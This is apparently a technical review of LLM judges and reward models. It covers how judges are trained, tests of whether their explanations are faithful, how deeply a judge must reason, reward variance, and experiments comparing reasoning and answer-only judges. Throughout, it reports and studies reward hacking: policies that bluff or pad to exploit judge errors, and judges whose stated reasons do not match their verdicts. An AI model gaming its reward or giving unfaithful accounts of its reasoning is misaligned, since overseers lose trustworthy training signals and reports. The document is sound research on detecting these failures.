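If the verdict is wrong, the reward is 0. If the verdict is right, the reward is 0.75 when the three matches come at positions 1, 2 and 3, and about 0.36 when they come at positions 3, 4 and 5. The judge therefore learns to put its best reasons first. But unmatched reasons at the end of the list don't lower the reward, so the formula does little to discourage padding.

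This reward is stricter than the one with the $\lambda$ bonus. A right verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing, the same as a wrong verdict, even if the judge gave good reasons that the annotator didn't mention.

The researchers also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons. The judge then wrote verdicts that contradicted its reasoning, because the reward did not depend on whether the two agreed. A judge can evidently learn to produce the reasons people give without basing its verdict on them.

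Rewarding only the verdict caused a different problem. The share of correct verdicts in training was nearly the same with either reward, but the reasons got worse:

| Percentage | Before training | Verdict reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general tasks | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.05 |

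The gain on general tasks is large, but the judge had trained on reasons from the same dataset. On creative writing, where the annotators were different, the combined reward mostly prevented a decline, and consistency ended only 1.4 points above where it started.

The combined reward also improved accuracy. On JudgeBench, a 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1% with the combined reward and 70.0% with the verdict reward, and a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% and 75.7%. On RM-Bench, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. A policy trained with the larger judge scored 69.1% with the combined reward and 62.0% with the verdict reward on the creative writing part of Arena Hard v2, a chat benchmark. On hard prompts, it scored 21.2% and 19.1%, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

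The policy results don't show that better reasons caused the difference, since the judge with better reasons was also more accurate. A list of four human reasons contains much more information than one label, so the judge may have learned more from each example. This is a good argument for collecting reasons, but it doesn't show whether the judge's verdicts depend on the reasons it writes.

### Changing the response or the criterion

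Testing whether an explanation accounts for the score requires an experiment that changes one thing and checks whether the verdict changes as the explanation implies. The evidence that RM-R1 follows its own rubric, for example, is a case study, and reading one judgement can't show what the verdict would have been if the response had met a different criterion.

The most direct test of a rubric judge is to change the response so that it fails a criterion it used to pass. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took one criterion from each of 500 HealthBench conversations and had a small language model write one response that met it and one that broke it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave both expected verdicts in only 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs. Random guessing would do so in 25%.

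Bagaria and colleagues also kept the response and reversed the criterion, so a response that had passed should now fail. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of responses by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those by a Llama model. They checked the rewritten responses and criteria by hand but acknowledge that some may have been faulty. The judge was also small and fairly old. A stronger judge would probably do better, but anyone who relies on one can run the same test.

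In a separate result from their study, a classifier given only the text of a criterion predicted the judge's verdict better than chance. This is weaker evidence that the judge reacts to the criterion's wording, because some criteria are harder to meet, and a perfect judge would also fail more responses on those.

With a whole rubric, we can also check whether changing the score on one criterion leaves the others unchanged. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes a method in which a language model edits a response to pass or fail one criterion, without seeing the criterion whose score the researchers will measure. They then count how many other criteria change in the same direction. Suppose the edit adds advice to call an ambulance, and the score for plain language also rises. The two criteria might overlap, the edit might also have changed the wording,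 or the judge might have raised every score because it rated the response better overall. Only the last is a fault in the judge, so someone has to read the edits.

Scores also change by chance. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), repeated verdicts on the same response and criterion agreed 94.6% to 95.2% of the time. With a rubric of 20 criteria, about one verdict would change on average even if nobody edited the response. To allow for this, the tester should judge the original response several times and try edits that shouldn't affect any criterion.

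Judging each criterion in a separate call helps to stop one score from influencing another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method because of the halo effect, but a good overall impression can still affect every call. Human graders are an imperfect standard because they show the halo effect too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models with human raters on two sets of essays and found that, after a statistical adjustment, the humans showed more halo than the models' median. On the first set, the median for the models was 0.19, and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median was 0.37, and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59.

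### Changing the reasoning

Another test is to edit the judge's written reasoning while leaving the response unchanged. In the cable-bill example, the reasoning judge recalculated the price of the bundle as $16 and rejected the solution. We could keep its text up to the verdict, change the price to $8, adjust the later sums to match, and sample the verdict 20 times. If the verdict depends on that calculation, "No" should become less common. As a control, we could reword the original calculation without changing its meaning.

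If the verdict stays the same, the judge may have reached it before writing the calculation, or it may have detected the altered number and recalculated the price. Cheah and colleagues use "causal faithfulness" to mean that the verdict depends on the written reasoning, and mention earlier experiments that deleted reasoning or inserted mistakes. They use "explanatory faithfulness" to mean that the explanation reflects how the model decided. An explanation written after the score, like the short ones from R3, can't be causally faithful, but it could still accurately describe how the model decided.

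A changed verdict doesn't fully prove that the explanation accounts for the score either. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) changed judges' verdicts by altering their internal activations, but it doesn't claim that the judges had used those signals to reach their original verdicts. Similarly, an inserted mistake may change a verdict because it is conspicuous, even if the sentence it replaced had no effect.

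### Cues that shouldn't matter

Testers can also add something irrelevant and see whether it affects the verdict or the explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five open judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on pairs of summaries that paraphrased each other. They told the judge that one summary came from a language model and the other from an older summarization program, then swapped the labels or replaced them with meaningless badges.

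The explanations changed a lot even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of about 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between explanations written with and without labels. By their formula, the two texts' embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) would point in largely opposite directions, which would be odd for two comments on the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. An explanation that merely mentions the labels would also differ from one written without them, so the change alone doesn't prove rationalization.

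The results for verdicts are easier to interpret. The judges first saw false labels and then the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made almost no difference (76% to 82%). A method that locks in the evidence first lowered the rate to between 5% and 22%.

In that method, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the text, and may not yet give a verdict. It then scores each criterion from these notes alone, and finally combines the scores into a verdict. This is a useful design for a rubric judge, but it produced many more ties. Ties were the right answer for most of these near-identical pairs, so the method had an advantage on this test. Tapwal and colleagues studied only summaries and gave no confidence intervals.

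Naming criteria without locking the evidence sometimes made the judges more susceptible to padding. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts shifted toward it by 4 to 11 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and by 9 to 14 with the criteria. Perhaps the criteria gave the judges more places to reward length, for example under completeness.

To test whether a model's explanations reveal what influenced its answers, Cheah and colleagues insert a word or phrase into a question and record whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. In one example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. The score is the correlation, across many examples, between an insertion's influence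 on the answer and its mention in the explanation, so a model can't do well by mentioning every insertion or none.

After models were trained to predict which insertions would change their answers, the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still left those insertions out of their explanations. GRPO training that rewarded them for mentioning an insertion if and only if it had changed the answer raised the faithfulness score from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset not used in training. Training on one type of insertion helped little with another. These models answered questions rather than judging responses, but the same reward could apply to a judge. It would not require human-provided reasons, but the judge would need new tests as it changed.

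### Do the criterion scores add up?

When a judge gives both criterion scores and an overall verdict, a simple check is whether the first predict the second. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) fits a regression,

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k f_{ik} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the verdict on response $i$ and $f_{ik}$ is its score on criterion $k$. It also fits a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria interact. The result is the share of the variation in verdicts that the criterion scores explain. The paper cites earlier values from 0.10 for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini.

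A value of 0.10 is a bad sign because it means the listed criteria account for very little of the verdict, though random variation in the scores would also lower the value. A high value is not fully reassuring, because a strong halo effect would also produce one.

Developers can avoid the mismatch by having a program compute the verdict from the judge's criterion scores, using a weighted sum or a simpler rule. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the judge answers yes or no to each check, and an output passes only if every answer is yes. The explanation of the total is then faithful by construction. Developers still need the tests that change the response to find out whether the judge had good grounds for each answer.

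### RewardExplainer's add-and-remove test

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often explanations of scalar reward models still hold after changes in both directions. These reward models output only a score, so a second language model has to propose the explanations. It is given a prompt, two responses and which one scored higher, and it proposes specific features that might account for the difference.

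For each feature, a third model makes two edits. It adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. The explainer first learns by imitating GPT-4o, and then DPO trains it to prefer features that passed both tests over features that didn't.

He and colleagues tested three suggested features for each of 300 new pairs. With a reward model based on Llama 3, the results were:

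| Explainer | Adding raises the reward | Removing lowers it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation only | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, with DPO | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helps, and it lets a 4-billion-parameter explainer beat GPT-4o. But across all three reward models and three explainers, the trained version's suggestions passed both tests only 38% to 48% of the time, compared with about 25% if the edits moved the reward up or down at random.

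The edits also have to change only the feature in question. Two language models rated them above 9 out of 10 on average for this, but one of the printed examples shows how hard it is. The prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the suggested feature is answering directly before adding context. The lower-scoring response rambles and refers to cattle as having wings. The edit puts "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rises from 0.30 to 3.03. This makes the response more direct, but it also adds a clear, correct answer. Removing directness from the other response left it correct and lowered its reward by less, from 7.06 to 5.75. Both edits count as successes because the test considers only the direction of the change in reward.

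The explanations were still useful in practice. He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences in another reward model, based on Mistral, including one for polished language and one for precise-looking uncertainty ranges. They added these features to rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep rejecting them. Its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. A third reward model, which started at 76.9%, gained only about a point.

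None of this shows that a reasoning judge's explanations are faithful, but the test would be easy to apply to them. A tester could take each feature the judge cites as a reason for its score, add or remove it in the response, and have the judge score the response again.

### When the measures disagree

Different tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three common measures. The paper studies explanations that select or weight parts of an input, but a rubric judge can illustrate the problem.

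Suppose a response to someone with chest pain has three sentences. Two of them say to call an ambulance, in different words, and one says what to do while waiting. The judge's probability of passing the response depends on which sentences it sees:

| Sentences | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| One ambulance sentence and the waiting sentence | 0.9 |
| One or both ambulance sentences | 0.6 |
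| The waiting sentence alone | 0.2 |

One explanation says the response passed because of the first ambulance sentence, and another says it passed because of the waiting sentence. Let $s(x)$ be the probability for the full response, $s(x^{R})$ the probability with only the cited sentence, and $s(x^{\setminus R})$ the probability without it. Two of the measures are

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

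Lower sufficiency scores are better because the cited part should be enough by itself to produce the model's score. Citing the ambulance sentence gives $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$ and citing the waiting sentence gives $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, so the first explanation is better on sufficiency. Higher comprehensiveness scores are better because removing the cited part should lower the model's score. Removing one ambulance sentence leaves that score unchanged because the other remains, while removing the waiting sentence lowers it by 0.3, so the second explanation is better on comprehensiveness.

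The third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every part of the input a number. It is the average squared error when we use those numbers to predict the effect of changing the input, so it depends on which changes we test. If we delete one sentence at a time, the numbers 0, 0 and 0.3 predict every change exactly. If we delete both ambulance sentences together, their numbers predict no change, but the probability falls by 0.7, so the squared error is 0.49.

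Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" doesn't specify which changes to test, what result counts in the explanation's favor, or how to combine the results. These choices have to depend on the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice that an American lender must send when it refuses credit, which by law must give the main reasons. Some papers also use "faithful" to mean something else. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests whether judges notice a logically broken step in someone else's reasoning, and all three of its judges caught 79.8% of them. That measures how well a judge checks reasoning, not what determined its own score.

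When a judge will be used to train a policy, tests that add features are probably more informative than tests that delete them, because the policy can add whatever raises its score. As with accuracy, a good average over many tests can hide the one weakness the policy will exploit.

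## Arguments for and against matching the judge's depth to the policy's

A policy in training tends to find its judge's mistakes, so using a judge that reasons at least as deeply as the policy seems prudent. But long reasoning takes a lot of compute, and it may be unnecessary because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. The dispute is mainly about how many reasoning steps the judge needs, but its capability also matters when it has to solve the problem itself or needs knowledge missing from the prompt.

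### The case for matching

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, expect the reward model to be "at least as capable as the policy", and they use one language model for both roles. They train the policy from expert answers, and the reward model is a critic that compares each of the policy's answers with an expert's and tries to pick out the expert's. One of their test sets is DeepMath, a collection of math problems where checking an answer often means solving the problem from scratch. If a response gives only a final number, a judge without a reference answer has nothing else to check.

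A judge's mistakes can do more harm in training than on a fixed test set. Suppose honest work on a hard problem gives the right answer 30% of the time, and the judge always marks honest work correctly. The policy can also bluff, perhaps by confidently citing a theorem that doesn't apply. The bluff is always wrong, but the judge accepts it 40% of the time. Bluffing therefore gets more reward on average, so training reinforces it. The same judge could be 99% accurate on a fixed test set where very few responses bluff.

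The example also shows a weakness in the argument for matching. If a stronger policy succeeds 60% of the time with honest work, honest work earns it more reward than bluffing. A stronger policy is a greater danger to the same judge only if its bluffs improve faster than its honest work.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, distinguish soundness errors, where a verifier accepts a wrong step, from completeness errors, where it rejects a correct one. They consider soundness errors worse when a verifier guides a model's reasoning, because the model builds on an accepted mistake but can try again after a wrong rejection. In GRPO, a wrong rejection also does harm, since it makes a correct response less likely. According to Balcan and colleagues, learning a verifier with no soundness errors can take a number of examples proportional to the number of candidate verifiers, far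 more than learning one that is usually right. The verifier's feedback also changes what the model writes, so an error rate measured beforehand may not hold.

Some experimental evidence supports using a deeper judge. Liu and colleagues tested 1.7-billion-parameter judges and found worse reward hacking against answer-only judges than against reasoning judges, although both sets of policies eventually declined.

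### Serial computation

The most precise argument for matching comes from the theory of serial computation, meaning work in which each step needs the result of the step before. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers that make one more pass for each token they write. A longer input makes each pass wider without adding any steps. With $L$ layers and $T$ reasoning tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is roughly

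$$L \times (T + 1).$$

An answer-only judge generates no reasoning tokens ($T = 0$), so it has to do all its serial computation in its layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different amounts of reasoning make possible for an input of length $n$:

| Reasoning steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
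| Proportional to $\log n$ | Slightly more, but still not whether a one-way road network connects two points |
| Proportional to $n$ | Anything that requires tracking a fixed set of states |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

"Can" here means that suitable weights exist, which doesn't guarantee that training will find them. The limits also depend on unproven conjectures that most computer scientists believe.

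Tracking a ball under shuffled cups is a good example. Five cups stand in positions 1 to 5, and the ball starts in position 1.

| Swap | Positions exchanged | Ball's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | 2 |

In a shell game, if the policy answers only "position 2", the judge has to follow the swaps itself. According to *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026), a transformer without written reasoning can't track five or more cups through arbitrarily many swaps, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. With four or fewer cups, a fixed-depth shortcut exists.

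Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a version of this problem, combining a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without written reasoning, accuracy was about 20% in most cases, the same as guessing. The researchers then added the correct intermediate arrangements as training targets, still without letting the models write them out before answering. This didn't solve the problem, so the models apparently lacked computation steps rather than information.

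A network can follow every swap by combining them in parallel. It can merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it merges 3 and 4, then merge the results, so 1,000 swaps need only about ten rounds. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found that trained language models learn mechanisms much like this. The theoretical limit is therefore less strict than it sounds, because a network with more layers can handle a longer shuffle. In *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), small transformers trained on a similar puzzle tracked about 8 moves in one pass with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

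Ordinary language models do much worse. He and colleagues described the puzzle in words to Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without reasoning, none scored above 3%, even with four moves, and chance was 1.7%. With reasoning, the largest model reached 62% on four moves but only 29% on eight. Reasoning models can also lose track. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports that, on documents with 1,000 room swaps, three of ten models solved all five test cases by reasoning, and five solved at most one. A judge could therefore reason as deeply as the policy and still make tracking errors.

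Combining many short judgements doesn't get around the limit. *Let Me Think!* (2025) proves, under another standard conjecture, that one sufficiently long chain of thought solves a certain graph connectivity problem, while a majority vote over many chains of fixed length stays close to chance. Adding up 32 judgements, as DeepSeek-GRM does, can reduce random error but can't supply a long calculation that none of them performed.

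### The case against matching

Now suppose the policy writes down every position: 3, 3, 5, 5, 4, 2. If $p_t$ is the position it gives after swap $t$, and $s_t$ is the swap, the record is correct when

$$p_t = s_t(p_{t-1}) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Each check needs only two neighboring positions and one swap. To check line 5, for example, the judge needs to know that the ball was in position 5 and that positions 4 and 5 changed places. It doesn't need to follow the first four swaps, so it can check all the lines at once. He and colleagues conclude that a one-pass reward model can grade such reasoning if each step follows easily from the input and a limited number of earlier steps.

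A valid record proves the answer even if the policy found the ball some other way and wrote the record afterwards, so the explanation doesn't have to be faithful here.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way roads takes more than a few reasoning steps. But *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows that a fixed-depth transformer can check a proposed route by confirming that each road on it exists.

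Sometimes even a bare answer is easy to check. In Countdown, another task Cai and colleagues used, the policy must combine four whole numbers to make 24. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, it may have to try many combinations before finding $(7 - 8/8) \times 4$, while the judge needs only three operations to check it.

He and colleagues write that a verifier that could check a bare conclusion in one pass could also solve the problem in one pass. That is true for the cups, because we could run the verifier on all five positions in parallel and take the one it accepts. The argument fails when there are too many possible answers to try, as in Countdown with a long list of numbers.

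A rubric or reference answer can move some of the deep reasoning from the judge to whoever writes it. If the rubric gives the ball's final position as 2, the judge only has to compare two numbers. Someone still has to follow the swaps, but only once, even though a GRPO group of eight responses needs eight judgements. A criterion such as "the ball is in position 5 after the third swap" also helps the judge locate an error. This approach doesn't help with problems that the rubric writer can't solve, and a mistake in the rubric affects every judgement.

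It is less certain how much real work is serial. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial, but allows that parallel methods may handle most cases in practice. When He and colleagues replaced models' reasoning with filler text, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The models clearly needed their reasoning to solve the problems, but the experiment didn't test whether a judge needs as much reasoning to check a written solution. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) warns against using the theoretical difficulty of verifying and generating plans to predict how well transformers will do each.

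### Wrong, missing and uncheckable steps

How deeply a judge must reason seems to depend on the longest stretch of the policy's work it has to redo. If the policy shows its steps and the judge can check each one locally, that stretch may be very short, even if the policy reasoned at length.

**Wrong steps** are the easiest case. Suppose the policy misses the fifth swap and writes 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5. Line 5 is wrong, but line 6 is consistent with it, because swapping positions 2 and 4 doesn't move a ball in position 5. A rubric that gives equal credit for each line would award this response 5/6 for a wrong answer, so here the reward should require every line to be correct. Under that rule, even a small error rate in the judge matters. If it wrongly rejects 1% of correct lines, a flawless record of 100 lines passes only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the time.

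The judge also has to compare the record with the original prompt, since a policy could miscopy a swap and then follow the wrong version perfectly. It has to do these checks rather than trust the policy's conclusion. When He and colleagues shuffled the sentences of models' reasoning, accuracy changed by at most 4.5 points, because the answer was still easy to find in the text. A shallow judge could likewise pick out the policy's conclusion without checking how it was reached.

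**Missing steps** make depth necessary again. If the policy gives the ball's position only after swaps 3 and 6, each check covers three swaps, which is manageable. If it gives a position only after every hundredth swap, the judge needs enough depth to follow 100 swaps. Even small gaps may be a problem in practice. He and colleagues trained models to write only some of the intermediate results, and none did better than chance, while models that wrote every result were always right. Those models were solving the problem rather than judging a solution, but a judge must do the same calculation to fill in missing steps.

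A judge can refuse credit when a response skips reasoning that the judge can't fill in. This rejects some correct responses but gives the policy a reason to show more work. The judge should also check that the work is complete. Otherwise, a policy could track the ball correctly through the fourth swap, stop and answer "position 5", and every line would pass. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their framework in *Verify to Amplify* has the same limitation, since it checks whether steps are valid but not whether they make progress toward an answer.

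The best remaining argument for a capable judge is that **some steps are hard to check**. A judge can't check "This chest pain is probably muscular" by applying a simple rule to the previous sentence. It needs medical knowledge and has to consider the symptoms together, so splitting the response into shorter lines won't help. Checking a plain fact isn't always easier than producing it, either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier test with a Qwen model that found no advantage for checking on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Its own experiments with invented facts do find an advantage, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. Longer reasoning can't reliably make up for a fact the judge never learned, but a reference answer can supply it.

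### When all eight responses score 7

A judge can be accurate and reason deeply enough, yet still provide a poor training signal for a particular policy. If it gives all eight responses in a GRPO group a 7, the policy learns nothing from that prompt because the scores don't differ. The same judge might score eight responses from a weaker policy at 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7, and that policy can learn plenty from the differences.

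Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance. For a policy $\pi$ and prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

or half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses from that policy. The eight 7s have a variance of 0, and the weaker policy's scores have a variance of 3.75. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A judge that scores eight responses from 7.00 to 7.07 in the correct order is perfectly accurate on them, but the variance is only about 0.0005.

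Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the policy's expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. They also prove that the best reward model can differ between policies. For example, there could be two excellent responses and two reward models, each giving a high score to a different one of those responses and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first response but almost never the second can learn quickly from the reward model that favors the first and hardly at all from the other. The second proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response.

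In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with scalar reward models, using another reward model as the gold judge. They put all the reward models on the same scale first. Some of them had learned from the policy's own responses and others from a public dataset:

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
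| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold judge | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold judge with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold judge ranked everything correctly but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect models worked better than the uncompressed gold judge. After one epoch, variance correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement, and variance and accuracy combined correlated at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, including the deliberately compressed gold judge.

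High variance does not make up for low accuracy, however. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner, and reward hacking could reverse them. In a second experiment with several policies and four public reward models, the least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most but did not produce the best policies. The reward model that worked best varied between policies.

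These experiments mostly used RLOO, which compares each score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by their spread. GRPO divides by the spread, so much of the disadvantage should disappear if the small gaps between 7.00 and 7.07 reflect real differences in quality. An exact tie gives no signal under either method.

This kind of match doesn't require equal depth. A judge that reasons longer may find a flaw that separates two responses it would otherwise score 7, but a finer scoring scale or training on the policy's own responses may also separate them. In the table above, that training doubled the variance even though the judge wrote no reasoning.

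### What each position predicts

The positions make different predictions, which experiments can test:

| Position | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge must reason for as long as the policy | Judges with short reasoning fail as problems need more steps, and policies exploit this | They hold up on long serial problems with no work shown |
| The judge must be as capable as the policy | With the judge fixed, a stronger policy hacks it sooner or further | Hacking depends on the judge's quality alone |
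| The judge needs only enough depth for its checks | Visible steps or a reference answer close most of the gap between short and long reasoning, and removing them reopens it | Long reasoning keeps its full lead even when every step is easy to check |
| The judge must separate this policy's responses | Variance predicts early learning, and the best judge changes with the policy | One judge is best for every policy, whatever its variance |

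To test the predictions about length, researchers should compare judges that share a base model, training data and rubric. They should vary how long the judge reasons and whether it sees the policy's steps. They could also replace the judge's reasoning with filler of the same length. If the judge needs to work through steps in order, the filler shouldn't help.

An experiment on capability needs to pair several policies with the same judges. Wang did this but had only 12 combinations, too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap between judge and policy. In both kinds of experiment, researchers should also report how widely each judge spreads the scores within a group. Otherwise a judge might seem to benefit from deeper reasoning when it is only producing fewer ties.

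## Reasoning judges against answer-only judges in policy training

Judges that reason before their verdict tend to score higher on fixed tests than answer-only judges. For example, RM-R1's accuracy rose with its token budget, and it beat an answer-only judge of the same size. It's reasonable to expect reasoning judges to train better policies too. *Think-RM*, a paper on judges with long reasoning, presents written rationales as a more robust alternative to scalar reward models, which are vulnerable to reward hacking. It also criticizes earlier judges for reasoning too shallowly.

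Two experiments in 2026 trained policies against both kinds of judge, and their results seem to conflict. In March, Liu and colleagues reported that policies hacked every answer-only judge, while some reasoning judges produced policies that the gold judge rated very highly. In October, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that answer-only judges usually produced the higher-rated policies. Both teams built their judges from Qwen3 models and used a larger language model as the gold judge. The results probably differ because the teams trained their reasoning judges differently and chose different gold judges, although neither experiment can prove this.

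### A gold judge that reasons

Having people grade a policy's responses throughout 120 hours of training would be too expensive, so Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the team used these gold scores both to train the smaller judges and to evaluate the finished policies. A small judge that always gave the same scores as gpt-oss-120b would therefore count as a perfect reward model. If a policy's score from the small judge rises during training while its gold score falls, the policy must have found responses that the two judges score differently.

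The smaller judges had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. Qwen3 models can run with or without reasoning, so the same model could become either kind of judge. The training set was about 164,000 responses to a broad mix of prompts. Answer-only judges learned to output the gold judge's score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning along with its score, and then practiced with GRPO. If the gold score is $s$ and the judge's score is $\hat{s}$, the reward for a valid score was

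$$R = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81},$$

and an invalid output got −1. A judge that is off by one point earns 0.99, and one that is off by three earns 0.89. Unlike DeepSeek-GRM's reward, this one takes the distances between scores into account. In practice, though, the GRPO stage mostly fixed formatting. After distillation alone, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself without stopping. GRPO brought this below 1%.

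To measure static accuracy, Liu and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the gold judge's on 738 responses, using Krippendorff's alpha. For numerical scores this is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same response, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between scores paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The paper multiplies by 100, so an agreement of 89.3 doesn't mean that the scores matched 89.3% of the time. If random pairs of scores typically differed by 3 points, an agreement of 89.3 would mean that the two judges typically differed by about 1 point.

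The team then trained three policies with GRPO: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 prompts that the policies hadn't trained on.

### Answer-only judges failed at every size

Most policies trained with an answer-only judge eventually received the maximum score of 9 from that judge. The gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell badly for all four sizes of training judge and all three policies. Larger training judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would still prefer the 14-billion-parameter judge to a smaller one. But the training judge's scores keep rising after the gold judge's scores peak, so the developer would need an independent standard to notice the peak.

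Adding a KL penalty to the policy's training didn't stop the policy from hacking the judge at any of the four strengths Liu and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. They ran these tests with the Llama policy and the largest answer-only judge.

They also gave the answer-only judge a rubric, which is the most relevant test for rubric-based reward models. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge received it both when learning to score and when scoring the policy. On the static test, the rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning, but only from 87.8 to 89.7 after it. The policies still hacked this judge.

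There are at least two possible reasons. The gold judge wrote each rubric from the prompt, before the policy had written anything, so it couldn't list faults the policy developed later. The small judge also had to apply the whole rubric in one pass, without working through the criteria in turn. A reasoning judge with the same rubrics would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

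### Some reasoning judges did much better, on paper

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges again ended up with nearly the maximum score from their training judge, but this time their scores from the gold judge kept rising too. The gold-judge scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judge size still mattered, because the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge only softened the decline in gold-judge scores.

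Static agreement would not have predicted which judges worked:

| Judge | Training | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies, as the gold judge rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B answer-only | Imitates scores | 87.8 | Hacked the judge |
| 14B answer-only, with rubrics | Imitates scores | 89.7 | Hacked the judge |
| 4B reasoning | GRPO only | 85.1 | Hacked the judge |
| 8B reasoning | GRPO only | 86.0 | Hacked the judge |
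| 4B reasoning | Distillation, then GRPO | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B reasoning | Distillation, then GRPO | 89.3 | High scores |

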